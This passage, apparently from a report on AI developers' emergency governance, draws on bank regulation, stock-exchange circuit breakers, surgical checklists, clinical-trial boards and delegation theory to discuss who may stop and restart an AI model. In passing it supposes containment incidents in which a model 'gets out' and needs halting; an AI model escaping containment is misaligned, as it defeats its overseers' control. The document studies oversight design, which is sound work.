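A company can also make its rules slow to change. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules passed by the US Congress might take effect only after two years, and that changes should be difficult "in all but emergency situations". An AI developer would need a narrower exception, since every sudden shock is an emergency. It could let leaders tighten a rule immediately but make them wait 90 days to loosen it. Leaders who wanted to carry on during a shock would then have to break the rule openly.

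Leaders may one day need to drop even a well-guarded rule, and it is better if they can do so without losing the other rules. Engineers sometimes make one cheap part of a machine weaker than the rest, so that it fails first and protects the expensive parts. *Sollbruchstelle* (Lohmann, 2000) applies this idea to monetary institutions. In an AI developer, the weak part might be the numerical trigger, so that leaders could suspend a faulty test but would still have to report every alarm to the board.

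### When people obey a bad rule

People may also follow a rule after it has stopped making sense. Kocherlakota argues that the US Federal Reserve did this with the Taylor Rule after the recession of 2007–09. The rule is a formula that sets interest rates according to inflation and how far the economy is from its normal level of activity. It closely matched the Federal Reserve's behaviour before the crisis, and the bank's staff based their forecasts on it.

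In November 2009 unemployment stood at 9.8%. The median member of the rate-setting committee expected it to still be 7.0% three years later under the right policy, although members considered about 5% normal. They also expected inflation to stay below 2%, so fear of inflation doesn't explain their caution. No member supported the more aggressive option that the staff offered. A year later the committee decided to buy $600 billion of long-term assets to stimulate the economy, and again no member supported the staff's larger option of $1 trillion. Kocherlakota, who was a member by then, says his criticism applies at least as much to himself.

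The case is weaker evidence against binding rules than it first appears. No law made the committee follow the Taylor Rule, and its members had other reasons to hesitate. They seem to have stayed close to a familiar practice after conditions had changed, as the threat-rigidity thesis would predict. An escape clause would not have helped, because the members could already depart from the rule and didn't want to. An expiry date might help more, since it forces people to defend a rule again before renewing it.

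Kocherlakota also argues that, in general, free choice is better than a rule if the decision-maker's bias is small compared with the shocks that no rule can capture. He thinks this is true of the Federal Reserve, because he estimates its bias towards inflation at no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

The leaders of an AI company probably have a larger bias, especially if their own wealth depends on the launch, but the shocks they face are also harder to describe in advance. The test therefore gives different answers for different decisions. It favours a rule for deciding whether to halt a model, because the bias is strong and the action is simple. Deciding how to repair the model depends more on the details, and the bias is probably weaker, so the test favours judgement there.

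### Fixing the action or fixing the decider

Tucker thinks any set of instructions for a central bank will eventually prove incomplete, so the instructions should include a procedure for situations they don't cover. The Federal Reserve needs the US treasury secretary's permission for certain emergency lending, and the Bank of England needs the chancellor's permission to go beyond its published framework for supporting banks. Both rules specify who decides whether to lend, but leave that decision open.

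An AI developer could use both a rule that fixes the action and a rule that fixes only who decides. The first might require a duty officer to withdraw a model as soon as it scores above 60. The second might give the head of safety four hours to decide alone on any alarm that no other rule covers. If she has not decided by then, the model comes off sale until she does.

Choosing the decision-maker in advance works for dangers that nobody foresaw, and it prevents deadlock between veto players. But it doesn't by itself solve time inconsistency. Naming the official who will decide about dams would not stop people from building houses on the flood plain. In the launch example, a head of safety who made the same trade-offs as the other leaders would also go ahead if there was no fallback, and the product team would know that.

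One solution, suggested by Lohmann's cautious central banker, is to choose a decider who cares more about harm than the company does. Suppose the head of safety counts harm to outsiders double. After an ordinary alarm with no fallback, she counts the harm as $12 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of stopping, so she stops the launch. The team foresees this and prepares a fallback. In the exceptional case, where stopping would cost $50 million, she lets the launch go ahead. The result is the same as under the escape clause, but without any penalty. However, she will also stop some launches that should proceed, such as one where the harm is $6 million and stopping unavoidably costs $8 million.

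Either type of rule can fail if the people it names don't act. Tucker discusses a legislature that fails to decide during a financial crisis while the central bank has the means to help. He would not let unelected officials take the power for themselves, and he advises governments to leave as few situations as possible with neither a plan nor an agreed way of choosing one. A company can do much of this easily by naming deputies and arranging for the model to be withdrawn from sale automatically if none of them answers.

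## Have pre-agreed triggers worked in banks, markets and medicine?

Bank regulators, stock exchanges, surgical teams and the organisers of clinical trials all use rules set in advance. These rules have had mixed results, and an AI developer can learn at least as much from the failures as from the successes.

### Banks: a firm rule with a late trigger

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays a failed bank's customers, generally up to $250,000 each, from a fund that banks pay into. The bank's *capital*, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses first. If regulators close a failing bank before its capital runs out, the fund should lose little or nothing.

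In the 1980s bank regulators decided case by case when to step in, and they often held back. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reported that in about half of them, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected what had drained it. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. GAO testified the same year that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases.

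Regulators had reason to wait, because closing a bank does visible damage at once, while a bank left open might recover. Each month, waiting one more month can seem reasonable. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. The thresholds below were in force during the financial crisis of 2007–10. The risk-based ratio gives safer assets less weight, while the leverage ratio weights all assets equally.

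| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some unstable deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Harsher restrictions, which can include dismissing managers |
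| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank falls into a lower category if it misses any one measure, even if its other results are strong. The U.S. Code defines "significantly undercapitalized" only as significantly below the required minimum, and Congress left the agencies to set the percentages. A regulator can take a different action from the one the 90-day duty requires if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents its reasons.

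Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the financial crisis was the rule's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell below the "adequate" level between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
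| Open and off both lists | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the trigger, and their median loss was 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower where regulators had used prompt corrective action, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

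A loss of that size means the capital figures were badly wrong. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $94 million of debts. It recognises $4.2 million of losses on bad loans, which leaves it with $1.8 million of capital, or just under 2% of its assets. Regulators close it while its books still show enough assets to repay everyone. If the fund then loses 27.7% of the bank's assets, or about $26.5 million, those assets were worth some $28 million less than the books showed, ignoring the cost of the closure itself. The ratio counts only the losses a bank has recognised, and troubled banks tend to recognise them late.

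Many banks also lost capital too fast for a rule with several steps. Of the 270 that went through the process and failed, 108 skipped the first stage and entered the process already significantly or critically undercapitalized. Nearly half failed after being undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

Regulators usually had earlier warnings. Among 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But regulators didn't have to act when a bank was on a watch list. In a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced their first enforcement action within 180 days of failing. After June 2009 that share fell to about 22%, so regulators improved under pressure.

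An earlier trigger was possible. In early 2007 bad loans made up 1.29% of assets at the banks that later failed and 0.64% at healthy ones, and a year later the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%. GAO combined such indicators in a statistical model. For early 2008, the model estimated about a 20% risk of failure within a year for the banks that would fail without ever reaching the capital trigger, and about 3% for healthy banks. But if regulators act on a 20% risk and the estimate is right, four out of five of the banks they act on would have survived the year anyway.

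GAO's comparison probably understates what the rule achieved. It covers only banks that got into trouble, but FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the trigger, which may have kept some out of trouble. The 25 banks that did not hit the trigger were also larger and tended to have different problems, so they are a poor control group. Regulators particularly valued the closure rule because it gave state officials a reason to shut a bank despite heavy pressure not to, and gave the FDIC time to find buyers, who then bid more. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, reported with other inspectors general that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately, and blamed its shortcomings on its reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn.

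In *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015) compared the crisis with the bank failures of 1986–92. Banks held more capital in the later crisis, yet the FDIC's losses were much larger. The Richmond Fed, where all three worked, said one possible explanation was that the rule depended on accounting figures.

The same weakness reappeared in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within two days of each other, costing the fund an estimated $22.5 billion. Both had reported strong capital a few months earlier, but their customers could withdraw money faster than the banks could raise it. Since 2018, examiners had been criticising how the banks managed that risk. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it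 when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC took enforcement action against Signature one day before it failed.

Congress had tried to cover such problems in 1991. Section 39 of the amended law told regulators to set standards for matters other than capital, such as management and the quality of loans. In 1994 Congress gave regulators wide latitude over when to use Section 39, and they have rarely used it since, though the mandatory part of the law kept its force. FDIC officials told GAO that they had used Section 39 to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018.

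Regulators have a case for discretion. Federal Reserve officials argued that specific criteria would leave examiners little room to respond to new risks, and FDIC officials pointed out that the warning signs of the last crisis may not be those of the next. The second argument is good, but it also applies to the capital trigger, which nobody proposes to drop. After the 2023 failures, the FDIC told its examiners to *consider* escalating any serious concern that a bank had left unresolved for a full examination cycle. GAO doubted that this would have been enough at Signature, because an examiner can consider a step and decide against it. FDIC officials said they would make escalation the expected course. According to GAO's updates on its recommendations, Congress had not added other triggers by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures.

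### Stock exchanges: a precise trigger and a short stop

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6% in a day. The exchanges then agreed on *circuit breakers*, which halt all share trading after a set fall. The present version uses the S&P 500, a broader index, and compares it with the previous day's close:

- A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes.
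- A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

Each of the shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the close. A computer checks the index every second, so nobody has to decide whether to halt trading. The restart is also automatic, with the exchanges beginning reopening auctions when the 15 minutes are up.

The exchanges took more than twenty years to arrive at these numbers. They set the first triggers in index points, and a fall of 250 points was about 12% of the index in 1988. Share prices then rose so much that even a larger trigger of 350 points amounted to only 4.54% when it first halted trading, on 27 October 1997. Falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges moved to percentages and set the lowest trigger at 10%. This was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the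 Dow lost about 9% and recovered within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rule barred the lowest halt after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. The exchanges lowered the triggers to their present levels in 2012.

The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Trading halted at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
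|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, examines the halts on these days. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest part of the process was manual. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had changed hands.

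The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. There is little doubt that the halt mechanism worked, but the evidence that it calmed the market is weaker. The group consisted of the bodies that administer the rule, advised by trading firms, and it mostly compared the four days that had halts with quieter days. On three of those four days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so volatility would probably have fallen without a halt.

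*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a better method, comparing how trading changed in affected and unaffected groups. It reports that prices swung more and trading cost more just after the market reopened, but also that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. It finds that the halts helped on balance.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

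An investor who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell before it does. If enough investors sell early, the rule causes the fall it was meant to interrupt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The usual example is China, where from 4 January 2016 a fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. Both triggers went off that first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. According to the MWCB Working Group, a committee advising American regulators wrote in 2016 of "some evidence from China" that selling intensified as the market neared 7%. China's currency was also weakening that week and its economic news was poor, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the selling.

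Evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether prices are drawn towards the level that triggers a trading halt. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell by up to 6.07% on 11 March without going on to reach 7%, and that on the four halt days it fell further after reopening but never reached 13%. It saw no sign of a magnet effect at either level. This is a rather indirect test, because the levels prices reached are weak evidence of how fast people were selling just before a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy looked at those last moments and thought that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trades just before a halt. The WFE study used more detailed trading data, but the WFE's members run the halts, and four halts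 are a very small sample.

The design of the rule may explain why China's experience was so much worse. Its two triggers were only two percentage points apart, and the higher one shut investors out until the next day. The American halt of October 1997 had the same features. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, the index fell another 200 points, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day. Many people in the industry believed that the closeness of the two triggers and the threat of closure had added to the selling. Investors have much less to fear from a 15-minute pause. The American market's 20% trigger does close trading for the day, but it has never been reached, so nobody knows whether investors would rush to sell as the index neared it.

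A trigger that freezes a project indefinitely could likewise make a team at an AI developer hurry to ship before the next test. A short stop with a known restart condition gives the team less reason to rush.

### Checklists for a crisis in the operating theatre

The banking and trading rules specify when to act, while a crisis checklist covers the minutes afterwards, when people under stress forget things they know well.

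Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested such checklists in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013). Seventeen operating-room teams from one teaching hospital and two community hospitals worked through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team handled half of its scenarios, chosen at random, with a checklist available and the other half from memory, so the trial compared each team with itself. Observers counted the critical steps each team missed.

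Teams missed 23% of the steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. All 17 teams did better with the checklists. Almost all participants (97%) said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient in such a crisis.

This is the cleanest experiment in any of the four fields, and the effect is large. But it measures steps completed by people who knew they were being watched, in a room without a patient, so it doesn't show how many lives checklists save. It also leaves out the hardest part of many real emergencies, which is recognising the problem, such as a cardiac arrest, and reaching for the checklist. Busy hospitals may not keep the lists within reach or train staff to use them.

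The result carries over fairly well to an AI developer, where a small group must also do a known set of things in a hurry. A list of steps for a containment incident takes an afternoon to write and might include halting the run, preserving the records, telling the owner of the affected system and waking the person who can authorise a wider stop.

### Boards that can end a clinical trial

A company testing a new drug wants it to succeed, and the doctors and patients taking part usually don't know who is receiving it. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board reviews the results so far at planned intervals and can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is clearly harmful or better, or very unlikely to show a benefit.

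The board can't stop a trial at the first worrying number, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. If they apply that standard at each of five checks, the overall risk rises to about 14%. The trial's protocol therefore sets a stricter standard for the early checks. Under one common scheme with five checks, the first requires a result that chance would produce about five times in a million, and the last requires one that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Many protocols also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

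The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 postmenopausal women, followed this procedure. On 31 May 2002 its board recommended ending the comparison of combined hormones with a placebo. The increase in breast cancer had crossed the boundary for harm set in advance, and a combined index of the main outcomes suggested that the risks outweighed the benefits. The women had been in the trial for an average of 5.2 years out of a planned 8.5. The organisers accepted the recommendation and told the participants in July.

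A monitoring board can normally only advise. The sponsor, which pays for and runs the trial, decides whether to follow the advice, but it would have to explain a refusal to regulators and ethics committees, which few sponsors want to do. Economists recommend a similar arrangement for central banks, with a penalty for overriding a cautious official.

A trial that has ended for harm seldom resumes, but a paused trial can. A sponsor can usually end its own pause after the board has reviewed the case, but if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put the trial on hold, only the FDA can release it. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide after one participant in Britain fell ill with neurological symptoms. The British regulator let the trial there resume on 12 September, within a week. The American trial stayed paused several times as long because it needed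 the FDA's clearance, which came on 23 October.

### What an AI developer shares with these fields

| Field | How measurable is the trigger? | How often does it matter? | Who enforces the rule? | What does a false alarm cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Exact, but late and based on the bank's own accounts | Hundreds of cases in a crisis, almost none in good years | Outside regulators, under a statute | A great deal: closure is permanent |
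| Stock exchanges | Exact, every second | Five days since 1988 | The exchanges, automatically | Little: 15 minutes of trading |
| Operating theatres | Staff must recognise the crisis | Rarely for one team, often across all hospitals | The team itself | Very little |
| Clinical trials | Exact, at planned intervals | Many trials every year | A board advises, the sponsor decides, and regulators can intervene | Sometimes a useful treatment |
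| AI developers | Varies with the kind of shock | A few serious cases so far | Mostly the developer | Varies with the length and breadth of the stop |

An automatic provisional stop looks well suited to a containment incident. The trigger can be almost as good as an exchange's, because someone can usually establish whether an incident has happened, and a short halt does little harm. An automatic restart like the exchanges' is much less suitable. Investors can gather their thoughts in fifteen minutes, but whatever let the model get out will still be there after the halt unless someone has fixed it.

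Capability shocks are more like the banking case. A test score is precise, but it records only what the testers managed to draw out of the model, just as a capital ratio records only the losses a bank has recognized. A model can be dangerous well before its score shows it. The banking record suggests adding earlier triggers that are easier to check, such as an unexplained jump between two versions, and attaching mild duties to them, such as further tests within three days. It also suggests checking whether the wording requires action, because a framework under which leaders "will consider" a pause gives them about as much discretion as bank examiners had at Signature.

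Trigger scores also go out of date. If every new model exceeds a fixed score, the trigger will soon go off too often, like the 350-point rule of 1997. Developers also run many tests on each model. If twenty independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A developer could, as trial statisticians do, require stronger evidence from any single test, or respond to a single alarm with a quick retest instead of a full stop.

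The largest difference is who enforces the rule. A bank can't waive prompt corrective action, and a trial's sponsor has to answer to a regulator if it ignores its board. But OpenAI's chief executive can decline the safety group's advice unless the nonprofit's board steps in. Even bank regulators often put off unpleasant decisions when the law allowed it, though they were outsiders with legal powers and, unlike a developer's leaders, had no profits at stake.

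A developer also has few real alarms to learn from, but rehearsals can partly make up for this. American exchanges test their trading halts industry-wide four times a year, although real halts have occurred on only five days since the exchanges created them.

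## Who should be able to stop work, and who may restart it?

A computer can halt trading on a stock exchange because the trigger is a number nobody disputes. Many alarms at an AI developer require human judgment, and the person who understands an alarm best often lacks the authority to act on it. The company can give that person the authority to decide, or have them report to senior leaders, who then decide.

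### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why superiors often approve what their subordinates propose. A superior who knows little about the options risks picking a bad one. If the subordinate knows more and wants roughly similar things, the superior does better to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps the formal right to decide.

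Suppose a chief executive and a safety officer both investigate an alarm. The chief executive has a 20% chance of finding the best response, which is worth 10 to the company. The officer has a 50% chance of understanding the options, and would then choose a response worth 6 to the company. If the chief executive keeps the right to decide:

1. In 20% of cases the chief executive knows what to do and does it. This adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the average result.
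2. In 40% of cases (0.8 × 0.5) only the officer knows, and the chief executive approves the officer's proposal. This adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.
3. In the other 40% neither knows, so nothing happens.

The average is 4.4, and the officer's knowledge settles the matter twice as often as the chief executive's.

If the officer gets the right to decide and nothing else changes, the average falls to 4.0, because the officer can now ignore a better idea from the chief executive. But Aghion and Tirole show that the officer will investigate harder once nobody can overrule them, while the chief executive will investigate less. If the officer's chance of success rises to 80% and the chief executive's falls to 10%, the average rises to 5.0. The share of cases in which neither knows what to do falls from 40% to 18%.

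The theory assumes that inaction is harmless, which is roughly right for an unreleased model. But inaction may be the worst outcome in a misuse shock, so the averages understate the benefit of the drop from 40% to 18%.

Urgency gives the subordinate even more real authority. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, and they find that the superior is more likely to rubber-stamp the proposal when time is short. A chief executive with half an hour to decide will probably approve the first sensible recommendation, so rival factions have a reason to fight over who writes it. Likewise, a board committee that hears of a shock only when management has a plan ready can do little except accept it.

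A company that keeps decisions at the top can also miss some warnings. In the theory, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may withhold information that would help the superior overrule them. When their aims are close, the superior's authority can instead encourage the subordinate to share more.

Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise they call *contingent delegation*. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior reviews the action afterwards and can reverse it at some cost. Suppose reversing a duty officer's stop costs $200,000 in checks and staff time. The chief executive will let a needless stop stand if it would lose the company $100,000, but will reverse it if it would lose $2 million. The officer still has good reason to investigate, and the company avoids the most expensive mistakes. A provisional stop works much the same way.

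### Ask for a report, or hand over the decision?

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a superior does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed person than to ask that person for advice, unless the conflict between their aims is large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

Suppose the right response to an alarm is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (full shutdown). The safety officer knows the right value but always prefers a response one point stronger. If the officer decides, the response will always be one point too strong.

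If the officer can only report, the chief executive can't trust exact figures, because the officer would add a point to each. The chief executive would learn to subtract the point, and the officer would then add more. Only vague reports remain believable. In this example the officer can credibly report "mild" for values below 3 and "serious" for values above 3, and the chief executive responds with 1.5 or 6.5, the middle of each range. An officer who sees exactly 3 wants a response of 4. That is halfway between the two responses, so the officer gains nothing by exaggerating. But the chief executive often misses the right response by two or three points.

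The table measures average harm by squaring each miss, so a miss of two points counts as four times as bad as a miss of one.

| Situation | Harm if the officer decides | Harm if the officer reports and the chief executive decides |
|---|---|---|
| Aims differ by 1 point, and the right response could be anything from 0 to 10 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Aims differ by 3 points, and the right response could be anything from 0 to 10 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
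| Aims differ by 1 point, but the chief executive already knows the answer lies between 4 and 6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

In the first hour of a crisis, a safety officer may know far more than the chief executive, and the two may have similar aims when deciding whether to pause work for a weekend. Both conditions favour letting the officer decide. The case for this is weaker when the decision is whether to abandon a model permanently, because their aims may differ more and the chief executive has weeks to learn the facts.

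Dessein also found that a superior who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict between the superior's and the officer's aims is extreme. An officer who expects a veto may propose what the superior will accept instead of what is right. This is a reason to let the officer stop work without prior approval. It is a weaker reason to avoid a later review, which can use evidence that nobody had when the stop began.

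The case for delegation has limits. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note that Dessein's main result may not hold if superiors are unsure when a subordinate's interests conflict with their own. In their test of such a situation, 466 participants played managers and workers choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations applied. The manager and worker wanted the same project in three of them and opposite ones in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched, but when interests clashed they disclosed the conflict in only 2% to 12% of cases.

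Managers kept the decision in 63% to 71% of cases, and they delegated more often when they could limit the worker's options. With limits available, they delegated in 35% of cases when the two sides' interests were moderately aligned and in 29% when alignment was weak. When they had to delegate fully or not at all, the figures fell to 15% and 6%. The all-or-nothing rounds came last, so experience may explain part of the fall. Still, a chief executive who would not give a duty officer general control of a model might grant the power to halt it for 72 hours.

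Leaders also keep decisions they would gain by delegating. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested Aghion and Tirole's theory in a laboratory and found that participants delegated in only about 40% of the cases where it would have raised their expected earnings. They predicted fairly accurately how hard their subordinates would work, so distrust doesn't explain their reluctance. They seem to have disliked being overruled, and those who had just been overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round.

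A chief executive may react similarly to the first unwelcome stop, and could revoke the duty officer's power within the week if it rests only on the chief executive's word. A written policy that cannot be changed without the board's consent would protect that power better.

### Stop cords and fire commanders

Car factories delegate the power to stop work very widely. Toyota developed the *andon cord*, which any worker on a production line can pull to call for a stop. The line usually keeps moving while a team leader comes to look, then stops when the car reaches the end of the work station unless the leader has dealt with the problem. Workers can therefore report small doubts without stopping the line each time.

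*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that Amazon has copied the factory practice of letting workers stop the production line. Its customer service staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. An AI developer could give its testers a similar power. The developer would need to run rehearsals, because a tester may go a year without a serious alarm, while factory workers get regular practice with small faults.

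A stop cord determines who can halt work but not who takes charge next. Fire services have to work out who is in charge whenever a small fire grows and more crews arrive. After wildfires in 1970, Californian fire services developed the *incident command system*, under which the first officer on the scene takes command. A more senior officer who arrives later can take over, but only through an explicit handover, so that everyone knows who is in command.

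*The Incident Command System* (Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, 2001) examines how a large fire department used the system. Commanders added roles as a fire grew and removed them as it shrank, and firefighters switched roles when the work required it. Authority over particular decisions could temporarily pass to whoever had the relevant expertise, even someone of lower rank. Crews could improvise as long as they stayed within the commander's overall plan.

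An incident commander can keep the formal right to decide while everyone expects the expert to lead on the expert's subject. This is a practical way to handle the gap between formal and real authority. An AI developer could name the first duty officer to respond as incident commander and let the engineer who understands the fault direct the technical work.

Bigley and Roberts studied one fire department and did not compare it with departments that worked differently, so their study shows how the system can work but not how much it improves results. Firefighters also share a goal more fully than a developer's safety and product teams do. Letting authority move to an expert is riskier if each faction has its own expert.

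### The arithmetic of stoppers and approvers

If twenty people can each stop a project, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance that at least one of them does is 33% (1 − 0.98^20).

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action goes ahead if even one of them judges it worthwhile, so the person with the most mistaken view may decide for the whole group. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that each person should give weight to what the others think before acting alone, especially if the others have held back.

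The danger is greatest when nobody can undo the action. A researcher who publishes a method for making a dangerous virus can't take it back from people who have read it, whereas a company can restart a model it has halted.

Suppose one alarm in twenty is real, and each person who can stop the model has a 30% chance of recognising a real danger in time. Missing a real danger costs $100 million. The next table compares needless stops that the company can quickly undo, which cost $0.5 million each, with needless stops that cost $20 million each.

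| People who can stop the model | Chance of a needless stop when the alarm is false | Chance of a stop when the danger is real | Average cost per alarm if a needless stop costs $0.5 million | Average cost per alarm if it costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | $3.5 million | $3.9 million |
| 5 | 10% | 83% | $0.9 million | $2.7 million |
| 10 | 18% | 97% | $0.2 million | $3.6 million |
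| 20 | 33% | 99.9% | $0.2 million | $6.3 million |

Letting twenty people stop a model is slightly better than letting ten do so if the company can undo a stop cheaply, but otherwise five is better than either. Twenty is better than five as long as a needless stop costs less than about $3.7 million. A company can therefore let more people stop a model if it first makes restarting cheap, for example by saving work in progress and arranging a substitute for customers to use.

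Requiring a second person to agree to a stop would help during the day. With twenty people available, it would cut the chance of a needless stop from 33% to 6%, and the chance of catching a real danger only from 99.9% to 99.2%. At night, when perhaps three people are on duty, it would cut the chance of catching a real danger from 66% to 22%. A developer could apply the two-person rule during office hours only.

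As with vetoes, these figures assume independent judgement. Twenty people who rely on the same faulty test will all be wrong together.

Requiring more people to approve a withdrawal, or giving more people a veto over it, makes it more likely to be wrongly blocked. If five people must all agree to withdraw a dangerous model, and each independently and wrongly refuses 20% of the time, at least one will block the withdrawal in 67% of cases.

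### Restarting

The case for requiring several signatures to release a model also applies to restarting one. If each approver independently accepts 80% of safe restarts and 30% of unsafe ones, requiring both of two approvers to agree would allow 64% of safe restarts and 9% of unsafe ones.

If a team can keep asking to restart, even a strict approval requirement will eventually fail. Suppose two approvers together have a 9% chance of accepting an unsafe restart each time they are asked. If they judge each request independently, they have a 38% chance of accepting at least one of five. Approvers should therefore refuse to consider another request until the team has new evidence.

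Approvers also need their own source of information. Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests that busy approvers will tend to accept the project team's report if it is the only one. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a company puts a corrected model back on sale, ideally with outside auditors and testers. They want an extremely high bar for bringing back any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and they accept that some models should never return.

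Requiring too many approvals can also delay a restart. AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could resume one of its paused vaccine trials, a process that O'Brien and colleagues call cumbersome. A similar process could keep a useful AI model off the market long after engineers had repaired it.

Restarting in stages makes each decision smaller. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI examined its halted research tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume. If a developer's contracts promise customers almost uninterrupted service, every hour the service is unavailable adds pressure to restart, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions for emergencies into those contracts.

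### What O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed

O'Brien and colleagues wrote for companies that give customers access to their models over the internet, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. They advised developers to decide in advance who has the authority to restrict a model, so that developers restrict it when they need to and not otherwise. They declined to recommend how to divide that authority, but they identified three choices that a developer has to make.

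- **Automation.** Software should act by itself where a person would be too slow, such as when a model is about to give a user instructions for making a dangerous virus. People should still be able to act when no threshold has triggered, because the thresholds will miss some dangers.
- **Shared authority.** A developer can let any of several people stop a model, as Toyota does with its production line.
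- **Binding force.** A developer can build some responses into its software. It can support others with public commitments or penalties for staff who ignore them, and governments can require companies to have response plans.

They also asked developers to settle who takes over when senior leaders are unavailable. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts giving strange answers between one and two in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader checks the written plan and shuts the model down without further permission.

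The example shows why a deputy needs full authority, not just instructions to keep phoning. But the leader turns out to be right, so the example doesn't cover the harder case, in which the chief executive wakes to find that an employee has shut down the company's main product over a harmless fault. Whether staff use their authority next time may depend on how the company treats that employee.

The proposal is most useful as a list of questions for a developer to answer. It doesn't settle how many people should be able to stop a model, or what happens if they disagree.

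### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a more specific rule. When OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

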